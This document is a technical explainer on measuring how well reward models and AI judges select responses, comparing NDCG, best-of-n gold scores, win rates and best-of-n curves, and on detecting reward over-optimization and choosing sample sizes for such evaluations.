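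In further tests on a smaller model, win rates tended to fall as the approximation used for training got closer to true NDCG. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a close approximation has flat stretches that give no training signal, and that it can push down responses that are nearly as good as the best. Counting only the top four positions of eight lowered the win rate on one test from 64.25% to 61.92%. Replacing the exponential gain with a linear one made little difference, as expected with labels between 0 and 1.

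Reinforcement learning can use NDCG without approximation, because it needs only a score for each finished ranking. *REARANK* (2025) trained a language model to reorder search results this way and tried three versions of the reward. According to the paper, dividing the score by the best one possible for the retrieved documents worked better than using the undivided score or the improvement over the original order. The divided score kept rising to about 0.8 over 100 training steps, while the undivided score leveled off after about 50 steps. However, the three rewards are on different scales, so their curves alone are weak evidence about which one trained the best ranker.

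## Measuring the gold quality of best-of-n choices

Precision at k and NDCG describe a ranking. An evaluator with labeled pools of responses can also run best-of-n selection on each pool and average the gold scores of the responses the overseer picks. This average is in the units of the gold labels and doesn't require choosing a discount or gain function. But it depends on n, and two overseers that tie at one value of n can differ widely at another.

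### Averaging over every set of n responses

The obvious method is to draw n responses to a prompt, record the gold score of the overseer's choice, and repeat. Each measurement uses n new responses, and the evaluator has to start again for each value of n. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) described a more efficient method in an appendix to *WebGPT*, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. The evaluator draws a pool of N responses per prompt, where N is at least n, and averages the gold score of the overseer's choice over every possible set of n responses from the pool.

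There is no need to list the sets. Suppose we sort the pool by overseer score, from worst to best. The response in position i from the bottom wins a set only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, it wins C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible sets. Its weight in the average is therefore:

weight of the i-th response from the bottom = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

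The estimate for one prompt is the sum of each response's weight times its gold score, and the evaluator averages these estimates over prompts. For a pool of eight, the weights are as follows.

| Position in the overseer's ranking | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.214 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.179 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.057 | 0 |
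| 5 | 0.125 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 (worst) | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The binomial coefficients get very large in big pools, but software can avoid computing them. The top response always has weight n/N. Multiplying the weight at position i by (i − n)/(i − 1) gives the weight one position lower. With N = 8 and n = 4, the top weight is 1/2 and the next is 1/2 × 4/7, or about 0.286.

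The estimate is unbiased (right on average) because any n of N independent draws are themselves n independent draws. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) derive the same weights in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* for a related quantity, the highest reward among several attempts. With pass/fail rewards, this becomes the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. They also show that no unbiased estimate of that chance exists when the pool is smaller than the number of attempts, so a pool of 16 can't give an unbiased estimate of how well best-of-64 would work. A pool of exactly n responses is enough for an unbiased estimate, but a larger pool gives a steadier one, because a pool of n contains only one set of that size and the estimate for each prompt then depends on a single choice.

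As with the other metrics, tied responses share the average weight of their positions. For the earlier judge whose scores were 80, 80, 80 and 60 (gold grades 4, 3, 1 and 0), the weights from the top at n = 2 are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, so each tied response gets 1/3 and the estimate is 2.67. The estimate is the same at n = 3 and n = 4, because extra draws don't help the judge choose between the three responses it scored equally.

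The method requires a gold score for every response with a positive weight. A later section covers the doubly robust estimator, which can work with fewer labels. Nakano and colleagues didn't have human ratings for all their answers, so they trained a second reward model on separate data to grade them. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, although the team expected it to overestimate quality for much larger n.

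### Overseers A and B at n = 2, 4 and 8

Overseer A reverses the order of the best three responses in the pool of eight, and overseer B reverses the worst three. At n = 4, A's estimate is 0.5 × 5 + 0.286 × 6 + 0.143 × 7 + 0.057 × 4 + 0.014 × 3, or 5.486. The table gives the results for three values of n. The perfect result comes from sorting the pool by gold score instead of overseer score.

| n | A's average gold score | B's average gold score | Perfect choice | A's recovery | B's recovery |
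|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.857 | 4.857 | 5.000 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 5.486 | 6.200 | 6.200 | 74% | 100% |
| 8 | 5.000 | 7.000 | 7.000 | 43% | 100% |

Random choice averages 3.5, so at n = 4, A gains 1.986 of a possible 2.7 points.

The overseers tie at n = 2, where each set is a pair. Picking the worse response loses the difference between the two gold scores, wherever the pair is in the ranking. A and B each make three errors, which lose 1, 1 and 2 points, so each overseer loses 4 points over 28 pairs. Best-of-2 quality is therefore much like pairwise accuracy, except that errors on pairs with a bigger quality gap lower it more.

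The weights show the same thing. At n = 2 they rise by 1/28 per position, so swapping two neighboring responses lowers the expected gold score equally at the top and bottom of the ranking if the gap between their gold scores is the same. A best-of-2 test would miss the difference between A and B. At n = 4, the step between the top two positions is 15 times the step between the fifth and sixth. The lowest three responses never win a set of four, so B's errors don't lower the expected gold score.

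### Gold-judged win rates

Some gold judges only pick the better of two responses. The evaluator then has to pair each best-of-n choice with a comparison response, and reports the gold-judged win rate, which is how often the gold judge prefers the best-of-n choice.

The simplest test compares the overseer's choice with one more random response from the same model. A perfect overseer's choice wins n/(n + 1) of the time. It loses only when the extra response is the best of all n + 1, and each response is equally likely to be the best.

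This ceiling is 67% for n = 2, 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64. When n is large, even a mediocre overseer's choice may beat a random response most of the time, which makes good overseers hard to tell apart.

In a labeled pool, the comparison response can be any response outside the set. At n = 4, B wins 80% of these comparisons, the highest possible rate, and A wins 76.4%. A achieves 88% of the possible gain over 50%, but its recovery in gold points is only 74%. A often chooses the second- or third-best response in the pool, which still beats most alternatives, and the win rate doesn't measure how much better the missed response was.

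If the gold judge gives scores, the evaluator can compute this win rate without direct comparisons, as the share of other responses to the same prompt that score below the chosen one, averaged over choices. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, convert a reward model's scores to percentiles of this kind to make them comparable across prompts. But grading the overseer requires percentiles from the gold judge, because the highest of n responses beats a fresh one n/(n + 1) of the time by the overseer's own scores, even if those scores are random.

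Win rates mean little unless the comparison response is stated. People preferred answers from WebGPT's best system, which used best-of-64, to human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. A fixed reference is useful for checking whether a product beats an existing alternative, but less useful for grading an overseer, because the win rate also depends on how good the model's responses are.

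Comparing two overseers' choices directly is a better way to decide between them. At n = 4, A and B pick the same response in 35 of the 70 possible sets, and B's choice is better in the other 35. At n = 2, they agree on 22 of 28 sets, and each makes the better choice in three of the other six. The gold judge has to compare only the choices that differ, which can save a lot of labeling.

Ties usually count as half a win, which lowers the highest win rate an overseer can reach. Suppose gold labels are pass/fail and half of a model's responses pass. With n = 4, a perfect overseer finds a passing response 15/16 of the time. Its choice beats a random response in 46.9% of comparisons, ties in 50% and loses in 3.1%, so its win rate is 71.9% instead of the 80% it would reach without ties. With pass/fail labels, the win rate equals 50% plus half the difference between the success rates of the chosen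 and the random responses, so it carries the same information as the success rate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the same connection in its theoretical analysis of best-of-n.

An AI gold judge may also favor the response shown first. Suppose it picks the first response regardless of quality on 20% of pairs and judges the rest correctly. If the best-of-n choice always comes first, an overseer that chooses at random appears to win 60% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties brings that overseer back to 50%. It also makes real differences look smaller, so a true win rate of 80% appears as 74%. The evaluator should report how often the verdicts conflict.

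### Best-of-n curves

One labeled pool gives an estimate of the average gold score for every n up to the pool's size. Plotting the estimates against n produces a best-of-n curve. These are the values for the pool of eight.

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.50 | 4.86 | 5.36 | 5.49 | 5.43 | 5.29 | 5.13 | 5.00 |
| B | 3.50 | 4.86 | 5.71 | 6.20 | 6.50 | 6.71 | 6.88 | 7.00 |
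| Perfect choice | 3.50 | 5.00 | 5.75 | 6.20 | 6.50 | 6.71 | 6.88 | 7.00 |

B's curve rises throughout, while A's peaks at n = 4 and then falls because A ranks three of the responses in the wrong order. Small sets seldom contain more than one of these three, but larger sets usually contain two or all of them, and A picks the worst one present.

The whole curve is the most informative result, but an evaluator comparing many overseers may want a single number. There are three common-sense choices:

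| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 5.49 (at n = 4) | 7.00 (at n = 8) |
| Final value | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| Average squared error from the perfect curve | 1.37 | 0.003 |

The highest value suits a developer who can set n freely and stop at the peak, while the final value suits a product with a fixed n, provided the curve ends at that n. Neither reflects much of the rest of the curve. Squared error counts shortfalls at every n, but large shortfalls dominate it. It also depends on the gold scale and on which values of n the evaluator includes. For example, A's error is 1.13 instead of 1.37 if we use only n = 1, 2, 4 and 8.

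Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the highest value to study how much training data a reward model needs. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. The overseers were smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of the gold judge's comparisons. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement took a larger multiple of the data than the last. (For the smallest overseers, a plain logarithm fit almost as well.)

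The highest point on a measured curve tends to overestimate the true gold score at that n, because the evaluator picks it partly for measurement errors that raised it. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can choose n on half of the prompts and measure the gold score at that n on the other half.

### Curves that rise and then fall

A curve like A's is a sign of over-optimization, in which selecting harder for the overseer's score lowers the quality that the score is supposed to measure. The evaluator needs gold labels to see this fall, because the average overseer score of the choices can only stay level or rise as n grows.

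Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels would have been too expensive, so the gold judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled the training data for overseers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As n increased, the gold score of the overseers' choices rose and then fell, and a simple formula fit the curves:

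gold gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here log is the natural logarithm, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is 0.90 at n = 16, peaks at 1.00 near n = 148, and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

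The quantity under the square root is a common estimate of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the model's output from its ordinary distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that this estimate is only an upper bound on the true divergence. The formula for the gold gain can still describe a curve, because d depends only on n. But treating the bound as the exact divergence does affect comparisons with reinforcement learning.

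Best-of-n is also a mild form of optimization. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach a divergence of about 10 before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses per prompt to reach the same divergence. A curve that is still rising at n = 64 is therefore weak evidence of what heavy training against the same overseer would do.

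Some flawed overseers don't cause gold quality to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, an overseer whose scores are all wrong by the same amount, so its ranking and choices are still perfect.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that random errors in an overseer's scores can produce several shapes for the curve of gold quality against n. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus a random error that doesn't depend on quality. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a higher score always means higher expected quality, and the curve never falls. If extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution, they account for most of the highest scores as n grows, and the average quality of the choices can fall back to that of a random response. In the worst case, the overseer's scores vary most for bad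 responses, so the highest scores tend to go to bad responses and selection can become worse than choosing at random.

Gui and colleagues also used four real reward models to choose among 256 generated answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically supported fall in the share of correct choices as n increased. When they were given only the answer, the share for one of them, a Tulu reward model, peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8) by n = 256. Answers in the top 1% of this reward model's scores were correct less often than average.

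The missing question explained at most part of the fall. When the team kept the usual format but masked the question, the peak moved to n = 96 and the fall shrank to 0.8 points, which could have been chance. The reward model apparently scored responses poorly when the input format was unfamiliar, so a developer who formats the overseer's input incorrectly could cause the same failure.

The paper also examined existing pools of 32 responses covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. Clear failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all of them were in code generation. But pools of that size can't show what happens beyond n = 32, and a flaw confined to the top 1% of responses has little effect until n is in the tens or hundreds.

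An average over all prompts can hide a decline on some of them. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) generated up to 32 images per prompt and had an AI model that reads both images and text pick the best. Over all 398 prompts, judged accuracy was still rising at n = 32. On the "new-object" prompts, it peaked at n = 20 and was 0.6 points lower by n = 32. This drop is small enough to be noise, particularly since the peak is the highest of many measured points. But plotting a separate curve for each type of prompt takes little extra work once the labels exist.

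A developer who finds a real fall in gold quality can use a smaller n or change the overseer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Scoring each response with five reward models and using the lowest score removed the fall, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, using the average score didn't remove it, because one reward model's very high score can still lift a bad response to the top. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) got better choices in a similar setup by subtracting a penalty from scores that the reward model was uncertain about.

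### Why the scores that made a choice can't grade it

Many AI judges give different scores to the same response when they score it more than once. If the evaluator uses one set of scores both to choose a response and to grade the choice, the result will be too high. Suppose every response to a prompt deserves 70, and the judge's scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of four scores averages 75.1, and the highest of 16 averages 78.8. Quality appears to rise with n, although all the responses are equally good. If the judge scored the chosen response again, the new score would average 70.

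This problem arises when a developer has only one judge and uses it both to select responses and to measure the improvement. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, solve it by using separate scores from that judge for selection and grading. The judge scores every response K times. The evaluator sets one of the K scores aside, chooses the response with the highest average on the others, and grades that choice with the score set aside. The evaluator repeats this with each of the K scores set aside in turn and averages the results.

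For example, a judge gives response x scores of 85, 70 and 70, which average 75. It gives response y scores of 75, 73 and 71, which average 73.

| Score set aside | x's average on the other two | y's average on the other two | Choice | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 72 | y | 75 |
| Second | 77.5 | 73 | x | 70 |
| Third | 77.5 | 74 | x | 70 |

The holdout estimate is the average of the three grades, 71.7, while using the same scores to choose x and to grade it would give 75. The score of 85 may have been luck. It helps x win in the second and third rows, but it is never used to grade a choice that it influenced. In larger pools, the evaluator uses the subset weights from earlier in this section, so one set of scores is still enough for every n.

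A single holdout estimate can be too low or too high, but Shah and Li prove that it is right on average for a judge that chooses using K − 1 scores per response. Their main theorem shows that a fixed table of K scores per response allows an unbiased estimate for a judge that chooses using J scores per response exactly when J is smaller than K. The theorem holds for every pool size and every n of at least 2, assuming that the scores are independent and that repeated scores for the same response come from the same distribution.

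The reason is easiest to see with pass/fail verdicts. The average value of anything calculated from K verdicts on a response is a polynomial of degree at most K in that response's chance of passing. The quality of a choice based on J verdicts is a polynomial of degree J + 1, because the verdicts used to choose contribute J degrees and the quality of the chosen response contributes one more. A calculation from K verdicts can therefore match that quality on average only if K is at least J + 1.

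So three scores per response are enough to evaluate a judge that averages two, but not one that averages all three. A developer who wants to use all three in the product can get an unbiased result by having the judge score only the chosen responses once more.

The split matters a lot when the judge is noisy. In one of Shah and Li's simulations, the judge chose among eight responses using one score for each. True quality ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and the noise in the scores had a standard deviation of 0.6. With eight scores per response, the split estimate had a typical error of 0.138, compared with 0.831 when the same score was used both to choose and to grade.

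Reusing scores does less harm when the judge averages many of them, and a biased estimate can then be more accurate than an unbiased one. With 16 scores per response and two responses tied for best in a pool of eight, the holdout method had an average squared error of 0.118 at n = 8, compared with 0.063 for taking the highest average score. The holdout method did better when all eight responses were equally good and n was 4, with an error of 0.045 compared with 0.080. Shah and Li prove that when a judge chooses with K − 1 scores and the noise is normally distributed, the worst-case error of any unbiased method shrinks more slowly as K grows than that of the best biased method.

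The independence assumption may fail in practice. If a judge overrates long answers every time, its repeated scores all contain the same error, and setting one aside doesn't remove it. Shah and Li simulated this by making 40% of the noise variance common to all of a response's scores. The holdout estimate was then 0.135 too high, on a scale where true quality ran from 0 to 1. All their tests used simulated scores, so it is unknown how well real judges fit the assumption. Even with independent scores, the method estimates the score the same judge would give on a fresh reading, which may differ from an expert's opinion.

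A separate gold judge avoids this problem when grading the overseer's choices, but not when computing the perfect curve. As an earlier section explained, noisy gold labels make that ceiling too high. If each response has two independent gold ratings, the evaluator can pick the best response with one rating and grade it with the other. This second ceiling tends to be too low, because noise in the first rating sometimes leads the evaluator to pick the wrong response. The true ceiling should therefore lie between the two, apart from sampling error. For example, if an overseer gains 1.0 point over random choice and the two ceilings are 2.5 and 1.6 points above random choice, its recovery is between 40% and 63%.

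## Which ranking errors each metric counts most

Precision at k, NDCG and best-of-n quality are all weighted averages of gold quality across the overseer's ranking. They weight parts of the ranking differently, so the same overseer can score well on one metric and poorly on another.

### A common scale

Pools vary in size, so it helps to replace positions with percentiles. A response's overseer percentile, u, is the share of responses to the same prompt that the overseer scores below it. The highest-scoring responses are near u = 1 and the lowest-scoring near u = 0. If q(u) is the average gold quality of the responses at percentile u, each metric has the form:

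score = ∫ w(u) × q(u) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

Here w(u) is the weight at percentile u, and the weights total 1. (NDCG also divides the result by the perfect ranking's score.) A weight of 1 everywhere gives the quality of a random response.

Precision at k weights every response in the top k equally and gives the rest zero weight. If k is a tenth of the pool, each response in the top k has a weight of 10.

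Best-of-n has no sharp cut. Each of the n draws is equally likely to land at any percentile, and the highest of them is below u only if all n are, which has probability u^n. The weight at u is the rate at which that probability rises:

w(u) = n × u^(n−1)

*Whether or Where?* calls this a quantile identity and notes that rescaling the overseer's scores doesn't change the result if their order stays the same.

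Half the weight lies above the percentile where u^n = 1/2, which is u = 2^(−1/n).

| n | Half the weight is on the top | Weight on the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.3% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 34.4% |
| 16 | 4.2% | 81.5% |
| 64 | 1.1% | 99.9% |

The same family of weights appears in *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking* (Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis, 2021), which describes many ranking metrics for pass/fail labels by the credit each gives an acceptable response at percentile u. Credit of u gives the usual measure of pairwise accuracy, and credit of u^q puts more emphasis on the top of the ranking as q increases. Best-of-2 therefore weighs errors as pairwise accuracy does (q = 1), and best-of-16 corresponds to q = 15.

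Clémençon and colleagues also prove that the same rankings are optimal for every metric whose credit rises strictly with u. A perfect overseer therefore gets the highest possible score on all of these metrics, which differ only in how they score imperfect ones. Precision at k is an exception. Its credit is constant on each side of the cut, so some imperfect rankings also get the highest possible score.

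Tied scores even out the weights. If a group of tied responses covers the percentiles from a to b, and the system breaks ties at random, each response in the group has a best-of-n weight of (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a). *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for repeated copies of a response. If 30% of a model's responses share the top score, best-of-16 gives each of them a weight of 3.32, nearly the same as the 3.33 they would get from a flat cut at 30%.

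### NDCG and best-of-16 in a pool of 100

NDCG without a cutoff puts much less weight on the top ranks than best-of-16 does. In a pool of 100, the first ten ranks have about 22% of NDCG's total discount, and the bottom 50 have 38%. Best-of-16 puts about 81% of its weight on the top tenth of a model's responses (84% if the sets of 16 come from a fixed pool of 100) and almost none on the bottom half. Errors among poor responses can therefore decide which of two overseers has the higher NDCG without affecting what users see.

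However, NDCG's discounts fall more steeply over the first few ranks. The table shows the loss, in thousandths of a point, when an overseer swaps two neighbors whose gold scores differ by one point. For NDCG, the gain is the gold score, and the discounts are scaled to total 1.

| Metric | Ranks 1 and 2 | Ranks 2 and 3 | Ranks 9 and 10 | Ranks 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
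| Best-of-16 | 24.2 | 20.8 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Best-of-64 | 407 | 150 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| NDCG without a cut | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average gold score of the top ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Swapping the first two responses lowers NDCG 31 times as much as swapping the ninth and tenth, but it lowers the best-of-16 score only 3.6 times as much. A swap changes the best-of-n score only when the set contains both responses and none ranked above them. The top two responses appear together in 2.4% of sets of 16, so their order seldom affects the score, but they appear together in 41% of sets of 64.

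The logarithmic discount also approaches equal weight at every percentile as the pool grows, which is why NDCG approaches 1 for every ranking of a very long list. Wang and colleagues worked out the limits for other discounts. Dividing by the square root of the position keeps about 32% of the weight on the top tenth, however long the list is. Dividing by the position makes the limit depend only on quality at the very top. If the evaluator keeps the logarithmic discount but cuts the list at a fixed share, such as the top fifth, the weights above the cut become equal as the list grows. With pass/fail labels, NDCG@k then approaches precision at k divided by the highest precision possible.

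### Rare errors at the top

Best-of-n can give a response a weight of at most n, so selection can multiply an overseer's pairwise error rate by up to n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that best-of-n is optimal for getting a high win rate from an overseer with few pairwise errors, if n is well chosen. If n is too large, selection can still favor bad responses.

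Suppose an overseer ranks the worst 0.5% of a model's responses at the top and orders everything else correctly. Its pairwise accuracy is 99.0%, but best-of-16 selects one of the bad responses 7.7% of the time, best-of-64 27%, and best-of-256 72%.

A second overseer makes the opposite mistake, moving the best 0.5% of responses to the bottom. Its pairwise accuracy is also 99.0%, but at n = 64 its choice beats a random response 98.0% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a perfect overseer and 71.5% for the overseer that promotes bad responses. Promoting bad responses does more harm because it puts very bad ones at the top of the ranking, where the weight is highest. When the best responses are moved down, the ones that replace them are nearly as good.

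### The weights in training

Zhang and colleagues derived the corresponding weights for training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. As the first section explained, the ideal solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(score/β), where a smaller β means stronger training. Their theorem makes two assumptions about the scores. The gold scores of the starting model's responses to each prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a one-to-one map turns gold scores into overseer scores with the same even spread. The average gold score after training is then a weighted average with:

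w(u) = e^(u/β) / (β × (e^(1/β) − 1))

Because the gold scores are evenly spread, this average is also the trained model's win rate against the starting model.

The weights don't depend on the one-to-one map, which a real overseer may not fit. If the overseer's scores are evenly spread, the formula still holds with q(u), the average gold quality at each percentile, in place of a single gold score. The assumption that scores are evenly spread matters much more than the one-to-one assumption.

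The theorem also shows that the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model depends only on β, not on the overseer's errors. For best-of-n, the divergence is approximately log n − (n−1)/n, and the table gives the β that produces the same divergence as each n.

| n | Divergence | Matching β | Best-of-n: half the weight is on the top | Training: half the weight is on the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
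| 2 | 0.193 | 0.437 | 29.3% | 26.1% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.203 | 15.9% | 13.9% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.0587 | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.0154 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The two sets of weights are similar at n = 4 and nearly identical from n = 16 onward. For large n, the matching β is about 1/(n + 1).

The theorem lets us calculate how much different errors lower the win rate. These are the win rates for four overseers at three strengths of training.

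| Overseer | β = 0.203 (like n = 4) | β = 0.0587 (like n = 16) | β = 0.0154 (like n = 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.4% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| Best 40% in order, the rest reversed | 76.9% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| Best 10% in order, the rest reversed | 49.1% | 79.9% | 98.3% |
| Best 10% reversed, the rest in order | 80.1% | 91.9% | 91.5% |

The second and third rows are lower limits because they reverse the order of everything below the correctly ranked top, which is the worst possible arrangement. An overseer that ranks only the top tenth correctly is almost as good as a perfect one when training is strong, but it leaves the model slightly worse than it started when training is weak, because most of the weight is still on the other 90%. Ranking the top 40% correctly is nearly enough to match a perfect overseer at every training strength in the table, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues'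 calculation.

The last row also shows that reversing the order of the best tenth lowers the win rate by at most 10 points, because even the lowest response in that group beats 90% of all responses. The collapse in win rate that Zhang and colleagues describe requires a bigger error. For example, if the overseer reverses the order of the better half, the win rate falls towards 50% as training gets stronger.

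### Where best-of-n stops resembling training

The match between n and β depends on overseer scores being evenly spread, which real reward models don't guarantee. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but training also uses the gaps between them. Suppose an overseer's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, except that one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw and scores 1.01. With β = 0.1, the ideal trained model produces such responses 1.1% of the time. If these responses score 2 instead, the ranking and every metric based on it stay the same, but the trained model produces them 99.5% of the time. Best-of-16 selects them 1.6% of the time in both cases.

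*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies the extreme version of this problem, in which very large scoring errors are common enough to dominate the exponential. It argues that a divergence penalty doesn't prevent the failure, although the reward models it examined didn't have such errors. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-n avoids the failure's severe form.

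Training on percentiles instead of raw scores removes the difference. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) converts each score to its percentile among the starting model's responses. This spreads the scores evenly, as the theorem requires. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) trains on the logarithm of the percentile u. Since u^(n−1) equals e^((n−1) × log u), the ideal solution with β = 1/(n−1) is exactly best-of-n. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) reaches a similar equivalence.

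Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence formula is accurate when a model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws, as with long free-form answers. For short answers, it can greatly overestimate the divergence. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, but the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and keeps rising with n.

Even a correctly calculated divergence is a poor measure of how much reinforcement learning has optimized against an overseer. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or over-optimization. Some of the change in a trained model is unrelated to the overseer's score but still adds to the divergence. The two methods looked more alike when compared by the overseer's average score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher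 peak in gold quality.

Training can also select much more narrowly than any test pool allows. At a divergence of 10, which is within the usual range for reinforcement learning, the theorem implies that half the weight falls on roughly the top 1 in 86,000 of the starting model's responses. Repeated rounds of selection also compound quickly. Sessa and colleagues point out that taking the best of n responses from a model that already imitates best-of-n is equivalent to best-of-n², so ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024. A developer who plans several rounds shouldn't choose an overseer by its best-of-2 results.

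### A and B under every metric

The weights also explain the earlier results for the pool of eight. Overseer A swaps r1 and r3, whose gold scores differ by 2, so its loss is twice the difference between the weights of first and third place. Overseer B's loss is twice the difference between the weights of sixth and eighth place. The table rescales every metric so that random ranking gets 0% and perfect ranking gets 100%.

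| Metric | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 79% | 79% |
| Best-of-2 | 90% | 90% |
| Precision at 3 (gold score of 5 or more passes) | 100% | 100% |
| NDCG@3 | 83% | 100% |
| NDCG without a cut | 70% | 98% |
| Best-of-4 | 74% | 100% |
| Training that makes each response twice as likely as the next | 70% | 99% |
| Best-of-8 | 43% | 100% |
| Top-1 accuracy | −14% | 100% |

A's ranking never changes, but its score ranges from perfect to worse than chance. The figures for NDCG, best-of-4 and training are similar partly by coincidence, because this pool is small. In a pool of 100, best-of-4 and NDCG without a cutoff weigh errors quite differently.

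### Matching the metric to the use

When a product shows only the top-ranked of n responses, the natural metric is the gold quality of the selected responses at that same n, reported as recovery. Top-1 accuracy gives no credit for selecting a response almost as good as the best one, and NDCG gives too much weight to responses that users never see.

Some products instead keep drawing until a response scores above a threshold. Every response above the threshold is equally likely to reach the user, so the right metric is precision above the threshold, or the average gold score of those responses if quality varies by degree. For a divergence of 1.835, Beirami and colleagues' formulas give a win rate of 94.1% for best-of-16 and 92.0% for a threshold, judged by the overseer's own scores. The threshold needs 6.3 draws on average instead of 16.

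The right metric for a shortlist depends on how the list is used. Precision@k fits if every item counts equally. If a person picks one answer from the list, the evaluator should measure either how often the list contains an acceptable answer or the gold score of its best answer. NDCG@k makes sense when people read from the top and may stop early. The test pools should be the same size as the product's, because keeping the top 4 of 16 responses differs from keeping the top quarter of everything the model could write. Some sets of 16 are weaker than others, so about 17% of the responses in a top 4 fall outside the model's top quarter.

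A developer who filters a dataset with a single score cutoff needs the precision or average gold score at that cutoff, with percentiles computed over the whole dataset rather than within each prompt.

For training, the closest match is a weighted average that uses the overseer's actual scores and the planned β:

predicted gold score = sum of gold score × exp(score/β) / sum of exp(score/β)

The evaluator computes this for each labeled pool and averages over prompts. Unlike a ranking metric, it responds to outlying scores, such as the 2 in the earlier example, if the pool contains any. If a single response has most of the weight in a typical pool, the pool can't test training that strong, and the evaluator needs larger pools or responses from a partly trained model. The formula also assumes that training reaches its ideal solution, so a short training run with gold-judged outputs is still the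 better test when the developer can run one.

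## How many prompts, responses and gold labels are needed

Repeating a test with a new random sample of prompts would give every overseer a somewhat different score. This sampling error depends mainly on the number of prompts. Extra responses and gold labels on the same prompts usually reduce it much less than extra prompts do.

### Why the prompt is the unit of sampling

The earlier labeling plan has 500 prompts with 16 responses each, which makes 8,000 graded responses and 60,000 pairs. The pairs aren't independent, because an overseer that overrates one response gets several of its pairs wrong, and an unusual prompt can affect all 16 responses. Shah and Li therefore count a prompt and its whole pool as one observation, however many responses or repeated scores the pool contains.

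Treating labels from the same prompt as independent makes results look far more certain than they are. In Landesberg's data, most of the variation in gold labels was between prompts. If we treated all 20,000 labels as independent, the standard error of the average gold score (the typical size of its sampling error) would be little more than half its true value. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% below the correct size.

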